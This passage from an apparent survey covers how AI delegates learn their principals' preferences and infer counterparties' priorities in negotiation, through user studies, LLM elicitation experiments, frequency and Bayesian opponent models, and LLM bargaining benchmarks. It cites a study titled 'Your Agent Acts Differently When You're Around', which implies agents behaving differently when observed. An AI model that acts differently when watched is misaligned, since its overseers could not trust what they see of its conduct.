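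Careless clicking probably doesn't explain this instability. The researchers discarded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, and in the larger study people went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time. Answers were less stable when people found the decision difficult. Close calls are probably also hard for someone choosing a flat, though that decision is unlike choosing which patient gets a kidney.

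A delegate that chooses its questions well skips the easy ones whose answers it can predict, which leaves the harder ones that the principal is more likely to answer wrongly. If each answer had an independent 14% chance of being wrong, ten answers would all be right only 22% of the time.

The mistakes would also be hard to notice. The strategies of Boutilier and colleagues never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. If the principal in the desk example wrongly prefers the low price, the delegate discards every w below 2/3, including the true one, and no later answer will restore it. The direct loss may be small, since people are most likely to waver between options they like about equally. But the delegate will also use the wrong range of w to judge other packages, where the loss could be larger.

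Asking each question three times and taking the majority would reduce a 14% error rate to about 5%, at three times the effort. Allowing some slack, as in the previous section's linear programme, takes less effort. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) limits the total slack to an amount that grows with the square root of the number of questions. Its method then chooses questions to raise the final recommendation's guaranteed utility. In the desk example, both packages are worth 0.5 at worst, so this method would rank them equally, whereas minimax regret favours the low price.

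Johnston and colleagues tried the method on 193 people recruited online, who compared policies for allocating hospital beds to COVID-19 patients. Each person answered one set of questions chosen by the method and another chosen at random, then picked between the two resulting recommendations. The method's questions outperformed the random ones by 21% at finding a policy the person preferred. This is better evidence than a simulation because the participants judged the recommendations themselves. But they had no personal stake in the policies and did not have to bargain with anyone.

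Allowing for errors helps if the principal has a stable preference and sometimes misreports it, but there may be no such preference. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session, the models for the same person made significantly different predictions, so people may have changed how they weighed the patients' features. Psychologists also argue that people often construct their preferences while answering. Someone who has never thought about balconies may start to care about them because the delegate asked. In that case, the order of the questions could influence what the principal wants, and repeating a question won't recover an earlier, truer answer. Boutilier and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside.

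Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues ran a series of user studies on how to design preference elicitation questions. Participants found it helpful to explore how their interests and preferences affected which outcomes came out as desirable. They also preferred giving emotional feedback to using a more finely graded rating scale, and didn't want to make an effort that seemed unnecessary. So a principal might accept more questions if the delegate showed what each answer would change.

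## Eliciting preferences in conversation with a language model

The methods described so far require principals to answer in a fixed form, such as a ranking, a comparison or a number. With a language model, they can just talk. A tenant might say, "I work from home and sleep badly, so I'd pay extra for quiet." A delegate can then work out that the tenant would rather live by the park than above the bar, without asking about either flat.

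The process usually has three steps. First, the model interviews the principal or asks for a written paragraph. Second, it condenses the answers into a description or keeps the transcript. Third, when the delegate needs to know which of two deals is better, the model reads the description or transcript and answers for the principal. With enough of these answers, the delegate can rank the deals.

A description of someone's preferences can also cover options that turn up later. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) give the example of someone who loves crisp, tart fruit and avoids fruit with pits. Given this description, OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked an apple first, then a banana, then a cherry. It put a date last because a date has a pit and isn't tart. A ranking of the other three fruits would not have been enough to place the date.

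The tenant's remark doesn't cover balconies or parking, but the model will still answer questions about them. Its answers have to rely on general information about people, which may not fit this tenant.

### Interviews and written instructions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with 388 people. It covered which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. In some groups, GPT-4 spent five minutes asking people open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions or for their judgments on invented cases. In another, people wrote a paragraph of instructions. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

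Questioning people beat written instructions in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written instructions on every topic, although the difference on the ethics of stealing bread could have been due to chance. The usual argument for rankings relies on an assumption about effort, but Li and colleagues asked people about it. People generally found being questioned less mentally demanding than writing instructions, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

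Written instructions may even mislead the model. On the email topic, GPT-4 did slightly worse with them than with no information about the person, though the difference may be noise. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

Questions might change what people want, as the previous section discussed. Li and colleagues saw no such effect when they compared the final judgements of people who had been questioned with those of people who had written instructions. But they compared group averages, so they could have missed changes that cancelled out.

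### Words or past choices

A principal can also show a delegate what they want by making choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this approach with written instructions in a study of 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent with those choices in view. Next, they made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. Claude's picks could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

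| What Claude knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Two past choices were enough to match people's written instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. The problem with those instructions seems to be that people struggle to put their preferences into words, since instructions written by Claude worked about as well as the choices did. Claude's instructions were also longer, averaging about 1,500 characters compared with 240 for people's.

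This matters for delegates because choices between lotteries reveal attitudes to risk, which a ranking of guaranteed outcomes leaves out. But the test favoured past choices, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Thirteen lottery choices wouldn't help a delegate pick a flat, while a sentence about sleeping badly might help it choose both a flat and a hotel. This kind of data also doesn't require a language model. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% of the new ones.

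The agent that learned from past choices did better for 46% of people, the one that followed written instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People couldn't tell which agent was better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked which one should decide for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. So letting principals choose how to be asked probably wouldn't help much.

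When the two kinds of information given to the model conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Two delegates with the same information about the same principal could therefore decide differently because they run on different models.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that lets people correct what a model infers from their choices. A single choice between two films, for example, reveals little about the reason for it, because the films differ in so many ways. The system has a language model write reasons for picking each option, then condenses them into a short list of features, such as emotional depth. After each choice, it shows the person in plain words what it would conclude about their tastes, and the person can confirm, delete or change each conclusion.

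They tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Restricting the model to the listed features improved its predictions of choices it hadn't seen, and people's corrections improved them further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles of their tastes. When the model is a delegate, corrections also let the principal catch a wrong conclusion before the delegate bargains based on it.

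### This person or a typical one

Claude predicted 65% of the lottery choices correctly without knowing anything about the person, and 74% at best after seeing 13 of the person's own choices. Chance is 50%, so general knowledge accounted for 15 points of the 24-point gain over chance, and the person's choices added only nine.

A language model's general knowledge of people can be mistaken for knowledge of a particular person. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a participant's choice better than another participant's choice did.

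A model needs no information about an individual to predict their choice between two lives better than another random person's choice would. It only needs to pick the life that most people prefer. Suppose a share q of people prefer the first life, with q above one half but below one. Two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², but a model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person with probability q, which is higher. If q is 70%, the probabilities are 58% and 70%.

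Assuming that a principal has typical preferences harms people in the minority. Suppose 80% of tenants prefer a balcony to a parking space. A delegate that assumes this of everyone will be right about 80% of its principals but wrong about every tenant who prefers parking. Tenants with unusual preferences often have the most to gain from a good negotiator. For example, someone who doesn't mind noise could rent a flat above a bar cheaply, unless the delegate insists on paying extra for quiet.

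More personal data doesn't necessarily fix this. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, language models given rich information about a person and asked to answer as that person would. The twins' answers were only modestly more accurate than those of the same model without the information, and their average correlation with the person's own answers was 0.20.

An earlier result looks much better. Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and the twins matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. The two findings are compatible because a twin can be accurate by giving common answers, while correlation measures how well it captures differences between people. Anyone testing a delegate should therefore compare it with the same model given no information about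 the principal, and check how well it does for principals with unusual tastes.

### Testing against people's own rankings

Rusak and colleagues asked 781 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to describe the tasks they like and dislike. The workers then ranked 50 tasks that differed in pay, length and content. They could earn a bonus if their description fitted their ranking.

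A language model turned each description into utilities by answering von Neumann and Morgenstern's gamble questions on behalf of the worker, who never answered any. The descriptions that Rusak and colleagues print mention things like short surveys, webcams and upsetting pictures of animals, but not risk. The gaps between the utilities must therefore come largely from the model's guesses, though the order of the utilities may well reflect the worker's tastes.

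The model's rankings were much closer to the workers' own than random rankings were, but the workers' rankings were a poor standard. Fully sorting 50 tasks from a random starting order takes about 39 moves on average, but the workers' final lists were only about 19 moves from the order they first saw. Most workers sorted their favourites, and sometimes the few tasks they liked least, and left the rest roughly where they were. MBA students who ranked 31 projects for a semester-long course also left their lists partly unsorted, even though they had days to think and would be affected by the result.

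The model agreed more closely with workers who moved more tasks. Rusak and colleagues take this as a sign that incomplete rankings make the model look worse than it is. That is plausible, but workers who rank tasks carefully may also write better descriptions.

Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose between two or three tasks, which is a much easier job. The tasks came from simulations of three ways to divide up work in a market. The first used the workers' rankings, the second the model's utilities, and the third the single task each worker had said they would apply for. When many workers wanted the same tasks, people tended to choose a task from one of the first two methods. When there was little competition, they favoured the task from the third, which was often their top choice.

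So the model's utilities can lead to tasks that people like. But the three methods also divide the work by different rules, so the follow-up doesn't isolate how accurate the utilities were.

### An umbrella or a raincoat

A delegate can rarely choose from every possible outcome, so its choices have to match its principal's preferences whichever options are available. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) proposes a way to test for this match while allowing for indifference between options.

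In one example, a person who wants to stay dry in the rain likes an umbrella and a raincoat equally. A jacket comes next, followed by a laptop and keys, which are equally useless. One agent only sorts the items into useful (umbrella and raincoat) and useless (the rest). Another ranks them strictly: raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys.

| Menu | Person | Sorting agent | Ranking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
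| Umbrella, jacket | Umbrella | Umbrella | Umbrella |
| Jacket, keys | Jacket | Either | Jacket |
| Umbrella, raincoat | Either | Either | Raincoat |

One of the two scores Karnysheva and colleagues use is strict preference overlap, the share of the person's strict preferences that the agent also has. The person has a strict preference in eight of the ten pairs of items. The ranking agent shares all eight and scores 100%, while the sorting agent shares six and scores 75%.

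The other score is a version of Kendall's distance, for which lower is better. It adds one point for each pair that the agent and the person put in opposite orders, and a smaller penalty, here half a point, for each pair in which only one of them is indifferent. Both agents score 1, because the sorting agent misses two of the person's preferences and the ranking agent adds two that the person doesn't have.

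Strict preference overlap does not account for invented preferences, but they can lead to a worse deal in a negotiation. A delegate that wrongly believes its principal prefers the raincoat might pay extra for it or turn down a cheap umbrella.

Language models also give inconsistent answers, which can depend on which option comes first. Karnysheva and colleagues therefore ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and treat the options as tied if the answers conflict. This is practical, but it doesn't distinguish real indifference from the model's unreliability.

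The remaining answers may still form a cycle. Suppose the model gets everything in the rain example right, except that it prefers the keys to the raincoat. It then ranks the raincoat above the jacket, the jacket above the keys, and the keys above the raincoat.

One remedy gives each item a point for every item it beats and half a point for every tie. The umbrella gets 3.5 points, the raincoat 2.5, the jacket 2, the keys 1.5 and the laptop 0.5. This restores all eight of the person's strict preferences but breaks both ties. The other remedy treats all items in a circle as equally good. The umbrella joins the circle because it is tied with the raincoat, and the laptop joins because it is tied with the keys, so one wrong answer leaves the agent indifferent between all five items.

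Karnysheva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the remedies on 40 objects that might be in a car, in 23 situations. With GPT-4, the points method shared 85% of the strict preferences and the merging method only 14%. Asking for a complete ranking at once scored 94%, but GPT-4 returned a usable list in only 7 of the 23 situations.

On the distance score, though, merging did best with every model. With Llama 2, it left an average of 1.04 groups of equally good objects, so the resulting ranking contained almost no preferences. Its distance was still 177, close to the best result of 167 and much lower than the 254 of the points method with the same model. An agent can do well on this score by being indifferent to nearly everything, but as a delegate it would accept almost any deal. Testers should therefore report both scores.

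This study used the preferences of a "model user" defined by the researchers, and the language models had to rely on common sense about which objects are useful. The test would work just as well for a real principal after an interview, but with 40 objects it requires asking the model 1,560 questions for each situation. The principal would also have to provide a ranking, with ties, to compare the answers with, which could be difficult because Prolific workers struggled to rank 50 tasks.

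### One paragraph, 300 answers

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, had a language model answer about 300 comparisons between sets of five courses for each student in a simulated business school. Some real schools assign courses using a form on which students put numbers on individual courses and on pairs that go well or badly together, but students often make mistakes on it. In the new system, each student also writes one description of their preferences, which the language model uses to answer the comparisons. A second program learns the student's utilities from the form and the answers, and chooses the next comparison.

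Before it chooses, the language model has to work through the courses in each set, the preferences they match, and the courses that complement or duplicate each other. These steps raised its accuracy on comparisons from 60% to 72%. Students ended up with sets of courses worth 19% more to them than those chosen from the form alone, and 74% of students were better off. In the same simulation, an earlier system that asked students to answer 20 comparisons themselves produced a 14% gain.

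In the first section's terms, the pairwise agreement rate between the learned and true rankings rose from about 63% to 69%. Among the best tenth of course sets, where accuracy matters most, it rose from 56% to 64%. These modest improvements in the ranking led to noticeably better courses.

Answers that are wrong more than a quarter of the time can still be useful because random errors tend to cancel out. Soumalias and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model with a program that made random mistakes. The gain was 27% when the program was right 70% of the time and 4% when it was right 60% of the time. At 55%, students did worse than with the form alone.

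A real model probably makes systematic mistakes. If it wrongly assumes that a student hates early lectures, it will repeat that mistake in many of the 300 answers, and asking more questions won't correct it. This may be why the real model gained less than the program with random errors, despite being slightly more accurate.

The gain also depends on how badly students fill in the form. When the simulated students made much milder mistakes than real students had made in a laboratory, the gain fell to 4%, which could have been chance. Every course in the simulation had unlimited places, so the results show how well the system learned what students wanted but not how it would share out scarce places.

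### Bidding for bundles

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of goods, because one item's value can depend on what else they get. Six items make 63 possible bundles, and few bidders would want to price them all. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a proxy that asks them questions and bids for them. The auctioneer collects the proxies' bids, proposes prices and an allocation, and checks whether everyone is satisfied. If someone isn't, their proxy updates its bid and the auctioneer tries again.

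Huang and colleagues compared several proxies by how many interactions with each bidder each needed to reach 75% efficiency, meaning an allocation with 75% of the highest possible total value.

| Proxy | Interactions needed |
|---|---|
| Classical method without a language model | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also guesses the values of other bundles | 4 |
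| Language model also starts with a question in ordinary language | 2 |

The improvement came from letting the language model guess the values of bundles that the bidder hadn't mentioned, and then from asking one question in ordinary language. Letting the model choose the questions made no difference. The proxies reduced their guesses by a quarter to avoid bidding too much.

The advantage was largest at the start. Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid that gradually switched to the classical method. The hybrid got close to a bidder's values much sooner, but the purely classical method needed about ten fewer interactions to learn them exactly. A delegate negotiating under a deadline would probably prefer the quick approximation.

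These proxies ask bidders what a bundle is worth in dollars and whether they would prefer another bundle at the current prices, which requires more than a ranking. These questions make sense in an auction, where money gives everyone a common unit, but they aren't easy to answer for bidders who have never thought about what a jar of plum chutney is worth to them.

### When a model plays the principal

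Neither experiment involved real students or bidders. Soumalias and colleagues gave a language model a student's numerical utilities, including which courses went well together, and told it to describe them in words. Their results therefore show that one model can recover much of what another has put into a paragraph, but not whether a student would think to mention those things or how long writing the paragraph would take. The system still worked with shorter descriptions, but a model had written those too.

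In the auctions, GPT-4o mini served as both the proxies and all 27 bidders. It generated each bidder's tastes, revised them for clarity and consistency, and added dollar values before the bidding started. When a proxy estimated what its bidder would pay for an unmentioned bundle, it was in effect predicting the output of another copy of the same model. General knowledge about what people want was very unlikely to mislead the proxy in this setup, because that knowledge and the bidder came from the same model.

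Huang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave similar values from the same descriptions. This shows that the two models interpret a description in much the same way, but the bidder who wrote it might have meant something else. The researchers suggest laboratory experiments with human bidders as a next step.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the service agent made a mistake, they tended to work around it instead of complaining. These behaviors made the tasks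 easier, so agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

All these differences would make a system that learns preferences by talking to people look better than it is, because such a system has the most trouble with principals who are vague, forget things or let a misunderstanding pass. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap. The simulators missed some of the ways people behave and behaved in other ways that people don't.

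How well a simulation works can depend on the topic. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented characters, it simulated people well in the tests on articles and email addresses, but not in the one on stealing bread. Anyone who uses simulated principals therefore has to check them against real ones on the same topic, which removes some of the advantage of simulating them.

Simulated principals can usually state their preferences from the start, but in *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) built a simulated shopper that can't say which features it prefers until the agent has taught it enough about them, for instance through examples or explanations. None of the five frontier models they tested got above 56% accuracy after five turns of conversation. The agents could find suitable products, but the conversations did little to help the shopper work out its preferences.

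This is closer to the tenant who has never thought about balconies, and it suggests a delegate should sometimes explain things before asking about them. But the shopper learns the way Saracay and colleagues programmed it to. Real shoppers might lose interest during the explanation, or adopt whatever preference the agent's examples seem to favour.

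## Inferring the counterparty's priorities

A principal has good reason to answer its delegate's questions honestly, but a counterparty may hide what it wants so that the other side can't exploit it. It still has to make offers, and the delegate can learn about its priorities from them. Negotiation researchers call this opponent modelling. A delegate can negotiate without it, as the maxmin strategy for alternating offers does, but may then miss trades that would benefit both sides.

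The counterparty's ranking of the issues is often the most useful thing to learn. If a letting agency cares most about rent and least about the move-in date, a tenant with the opposite priorities should pay a little more rent in exchange for choosing the date. In *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey of two decades of research, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) note that learning this ranking can be enough to improve a deal.

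### Counting what changes

Suppose the letting agency makes four offers in a row, and the tenant's delegate rejects each one.

| Offer | Rent | Lease | Move-in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Two years | June |
| 2 | High | Two years | July |
| 3 | High | One year | June |
| 4 | High | One year | July |

A frequency model assumes that the counterparty cares most about the issues it rarely changes in its offers. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) describes the best-known version, from an agent called HardHeaded. HardHeaded first gives every issue the same weight. After each new offer, it raises the weight of every issue whose value hasn't changed since the previous offer.

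Here the rent stayed the same three times, the lease twice and the date never. Each weight starts at 1/3. If each match adds 0.1, the weight for rent rises to 0.63 and the weight for the lease to 0.53, while the weight for the date stays at 0.33. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22. The delegate concludes that the agency ranks rent first, then the lease, then the date.

The model scores each option within an issue by counting how often it appears and dividing by the count for the most frequent option. High rent gets 1, and low rent, which the agency never offered, gets 0. The two lease lengths appear twice each, so both get 1. The agency asked for two years first, which may indicate a preference, but the score doesn't take order into account.

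According to Tunalı and colleagues, the model assumes that the counterparty steadily lowers the utility it demands, tries different offers instead of repeating itself, and concedes least on the issues it values most. Many negotiating agents break at least one of these assumptions. If the agency repeats its fourth offer ten times, all three weights rise together and end up at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. With more repetition they become nearly equal, although a stubborn agency may still care far more about rent than about the date. Other agents eventually concede on their most important issue and make up for it on several minor ones, so the model overrates the minor issues.

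A strategic counterparty can mislead the model without making a real concession. Suppose the agency knows that the tenant will refuse any rent above £1,300. It can alternate between £1,500 and £1,400 while always insisting on June. The model counts changes but not their size, so it will rank the date first and the rent last. The agency can then offer to give up June, which it never cared about, in return for a higher rent.

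### Reweighting the candidates

A Bayesian model starts with a list of preferences the counterparty might have and gives each a probability. After each of the counterparty's offers, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the offer would be if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) introduced an influential version for deals with several issues.

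To judge how likely an offer is, the model needs an assumption about how the counterparty concedes. A common one is that the counterparty aims for a target utility that falls over time. If a candidate implies that an offer is worth u to the counterparty, and the target at that point is g, the offer's likelihood is proportional to

exp(−(u − g)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how far from the target the counterparty is likely to stray.

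There are six candidates for the agency, one for each ranking of the three issues. Suppose the top issue has weight 3/6, the second 2/6 and the third 1/6. The delegate assumes that the agency prefers high rent, a two-year lease and June, and that it gets either an issue's full weight or nothing. The delegate also assumes that the agency's target starts at 1 and falls by 1/6 with each offer, and it sets σ to 1/6. An offer that misses the target by 1/6 multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.61, and one that misses by 2/6 multiplies it by 0.14.

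The first offer is worth 1 under every candidate ranking, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. In the second, the agency gives up June. If the date is its lowest priority, the offer is worth 5/6, exactly as expected. If the date is its top priority, the offer is worth only 3/6, so any ranking that puts the date first loses most of its probability.

| Candidate ranking | After offer 1 | After offer 2 | After offer 3 | After offer 4 |
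|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, lease, date | 17% | 29% | 39% | 54% |
| Rent, date, lease | 17% | 17% | 14% | 20% |
| Lease, rent, date | 17% | 29% | 24% | 20% |
| Lease, date, rent | 17% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| Date, rent, lease | 17% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Date, lease, rent | 17% | 4% | 5% | 1% |

The Bayesian model's most probable ranking is the same as the frequency model's, but the Bayesian model also shows how uncertain that ranking is. If the model's assumptions are right, the delegate can be 74% confident that rent comes first.

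If they are wrong, the model can quickly come to favour the wrong ranking. Suppose the agency repeats its fourth offer twice because it won't go any lower. The model predicts offers worth 2/6 and then 1/6. The repeated offer, which keeps only the high rent, fits those predictions better if rent matters less to the agency. The probability of the correct ranking therefore falls from 54% to 20%, and that of the ranking with the lease first rises to 55%. The calculation has counted the agency's refusal to give way on rent as a further concession. A strategic counterparty can produce this error by conceding more slowly than the model predicts.

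Parties concede at very different speeds. In a standard formula that Baarslag and colleagues describe, by time t a party has given up a fraction t^(1/e) of what it is willing to concede, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Halfway through, a party with e = 0.2 has given up 3% of that amount and a party with e = 5 has given up 87%. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore also assign probabilities to several concession strategies and update them along with the probabilities for the party's preferences, which helps only if one of those strategies resembles the real one.

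The number of candidates also grows quickly. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, not counting the options within each issue. Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version learns the issue weights and option values separately.

Scott Buffett and Bruce Spencer's method infers which items a counterparty prefers from its offers about what to include in a deal. If the counterparty first asks for items X and Y and later for X and Z, it probably prefers Y to Z, because a party that only makes concessions asks for the bundle it prefers first. The inference needs no numbers, but it fails if the counterparty starts with a bluff.

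### Whether better models bring better deals

Baarslag and colleagues write that nobody could tell which opponent model was best, because most researchers had tested their own models in different settings. They recommend measuring both a model's accuracy and how much it improves the resulting deals, since an agent can use an accurate model badly.

One of their accuracy measures counts the pairs of issues that the model puts in the wrong order. It counts each pair twice and divides by n², where n is the number of issues, so a pairwise agreement rate of p gives a score of (1 − p)(n − 1)/n. With three issues, a completely reversed ranking scores 0.67 rather than 1.

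For the weights of issues, though, the survey recommends a measure of numerical distance, arguing that the right order is usually not enough. Tunalı and colleagues argue that the order is normally enough for trade-offs. Whether it is enough depends on the trade. If the agency ranks rent above the date, the delegate knows that the agency would give up June to keep the high rent. But, as with the sofa, desk and lamp, the ranking doesn't show whether the agency would accept a low rent in exchange for both a two-year lease and June.

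Tunalı and colleagues report that simple frequency models have tended to beat Bayesian ones in practice. This is partly because frequency models assume less about the counterparty, and partly because they run faster, which leaves an agent more time to explore possible deals.

Their version compares blocks of offers instead of consecutive ones, so a single odd offer has less effect. It raises an issue's weight only if the counterparty seems to have conceded elsewhere, and it raises the weight by less as the deadline approaches. They tested it in 3,200 negotiations, half of them with the classic model, against five kinds of agent in eight scenarios. The Spearman correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the issues averaged 0.43 for the classic model and 0.71 for theirs.

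For whole deals, the correlation between estimated and true utilities averaged 0.78 for the classic model and 0.88 for the new one. So the classic model, like the equal weights in the tests on energy trades, estimated the utilities of deals fairly well despite often getting the priorities wrong. Tunalı and colleagues reported only accuracy, so their results don't show how much the better estimates improved the deals. The agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) still uses the frequency approach, updating its model after every offer and using it to decide when to concede.

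### Three packages each of food, water and firewood

Programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute. People may exchange only about ten in a whole negotiation, which is too few for counting, but they also talk. For *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) collected 1,030 written negotiations between people playing neighbours at a campsite. Each pair divided three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood.

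The researchers gave each participant a random ranking of the three goods. Each package of the top-ranked good was worth 5 points, the middle 4 and the lowest 3, so someone who got everything would score 36. Walking away was worth 5 points. Participants earned a bonus of 8.33 cents per point and prepared reasons for wanting each good, such as a long hike that required extra water. Because everyone's ranking uses the same point scale, a player who works out the other's ranking also knows the other's utilities. This is rarely possible outside a game.

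Food, firewood and water can be ranked in six ways, so a random guess has a one in six chance of being completely right and a one in three chance of naming the favourite. One published conversation shows why it can be hard to do better. The second camper's true ranking was food, firewood, water, but when asked about preferences, this camper first mentioned firewood, for bigger fires. When the first camper asked for water, the second replied that water was a little important to them too, although it was their lowest priority. The second camper then offered all the water for all the food, and finally settled for three packages of firewood and two of food.

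Anyone going by the first answer and the final deal would probably guess the ranking firewood, food, water, which gets two of the three pairs right but puts the wrong item first. The deal was still Pareto-efficient, with 19 points for the first camper and 22 for the second, because both correctly saw that the first valued water more.

Chawla and colleagues also labelled the tactics in 396 of the conversations. About 21% of the messages argued for the speaker's own need for something, 8% asked about the other side's preferences and only 4% admitted to not needing something. Such an admission is strong evidence because it weakens the speaker's position, whereas anyone can claim a need. Participants probably discussed preferences more than most negotiators do, because they had all watched a tutorial that encouraged it. *MindDial* (2023), which uses the same game to study dialogue agents that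 track beliefs, instructs players to justify their needs with reasons from their own table of values. A model tested on honest conversations like these may do worse against someone who bluffs.

Language models now play this game for simulated principals. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra plays a user who ranks firewood first, then food, then water. It tells the delegate to keep the exact values private and to open by asking for three packages of firewood and two of food. That offer is strong evidence of the ranking, from which anyone who knows the scoring could work out the values. But one such offer doesn't prove which good the user ranks first, because the second camper in the earlier conversation ended up with the same packages while ranking food first.

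### Combining words with offers

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* adds messages as evidence to the Bayesian model. A language model identifies which issue or option each message concerns and whether the speaker favours it. If the speaker favours an issue, the Bayesian model multiplies each candidate's probability by the issue's weight in that candidate.

If the letting agency follows its four offers by saying that rent is important, the probability that rent is its top priority rises from 74% to 82%. If it instead says five times that the date is important, the probability that the date is its top priority rises from under 4% to 53%. The method treats each message as new evidence and assumes that speakers are broadly truthful. Its developers suggest giving less weight to statements that don't match a party's offers, but leave this for later work.

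The method was tested on a negotiation over a sports facility with six parties, five issues and 720 possible deals, only three of which were acceptable to everyone. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played all the parties, and each version ran 500 times.

| How agents estimated preferences | All six agreed, only the lead party estimating | All six agreed, every party estimating | Lead party's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
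| Bayesian model, offers only | 45% | 56% | 189 |
| Language model guesses the scores | 40% | 32% | 163 |
| Bayesian model, offers and words | 46% | 62% | 159 |

When no party made explicit estimates, all six agreed 37% of the time. Combining words and offers therefore worked best on this measure, but accuracy explains little of the difference in agreement. When only the lead party made estimates, adding words reduced its error by 16% but raised agreement by only one percentage point, which could be chance. Direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the combined method, yet agreement fell below 37% when every party used them. The developers suggest that the combined method did better because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties, but those errors ranged from 99 to 217, not much narrower than the 96 to 238 for direct guesses.

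A looser measure is how often at least five parties, including the two with a veto, accepted the final deal. When every party made estimates, this rate was higher with offers alone (92%) than with words added (89%).

### A buyer who knows the demand

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tests whether language models can handle private information without a separate opponent model. A seller and a buyer negotiate how many units the buyer will order and what it will pay in total. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. The buyer knows which, while the seller considers both equally likely.

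This private information is cardinal. Both sides want money, so the seller needs to know how much profit there is to divide, rather than how the buyer ranks the issues. The best order creates about $2,160 of expected profit when demand is high and $960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand therefore has a reason to pretend that demand is low.

The two sides alternate offers, with messages, for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to agree. The prompts explain the payoffs and probabilities but not the best strategy. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which the seller also updates its beliefs correctly.

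| | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Share of the available surplus | 95.4% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the surplus after penalties for delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The penalties cut a party's profit by 10% to 60% for each extra round to test the possible effects of delay. A real exchange between language models takes seconds, and a principal whose agents can bargain that quickly may lose almost nothing by letting them take three rounds.

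In the benchmark, a seller who goes first makes an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low, and the two agree in the next round. The language-model sellers instead proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between the two levels of demand, which suits neither type of buyer. Language-model buyers who went first asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, which largely revealed their demand. Some buyers with high demand imitated those with low demand, but they did so least when they were impatient, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

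Stronger models captured more of the surplus, from 91.0% for the weakest group to 98.9% for the strongest. The weakest group also accepted deals that left one side with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them, while the strongest group never did. Most of these errors came from two models that don't reason before answering. Buyers made the mistake more often than sellers. To spot a bad deal, a buyer has to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand, whereas a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs.

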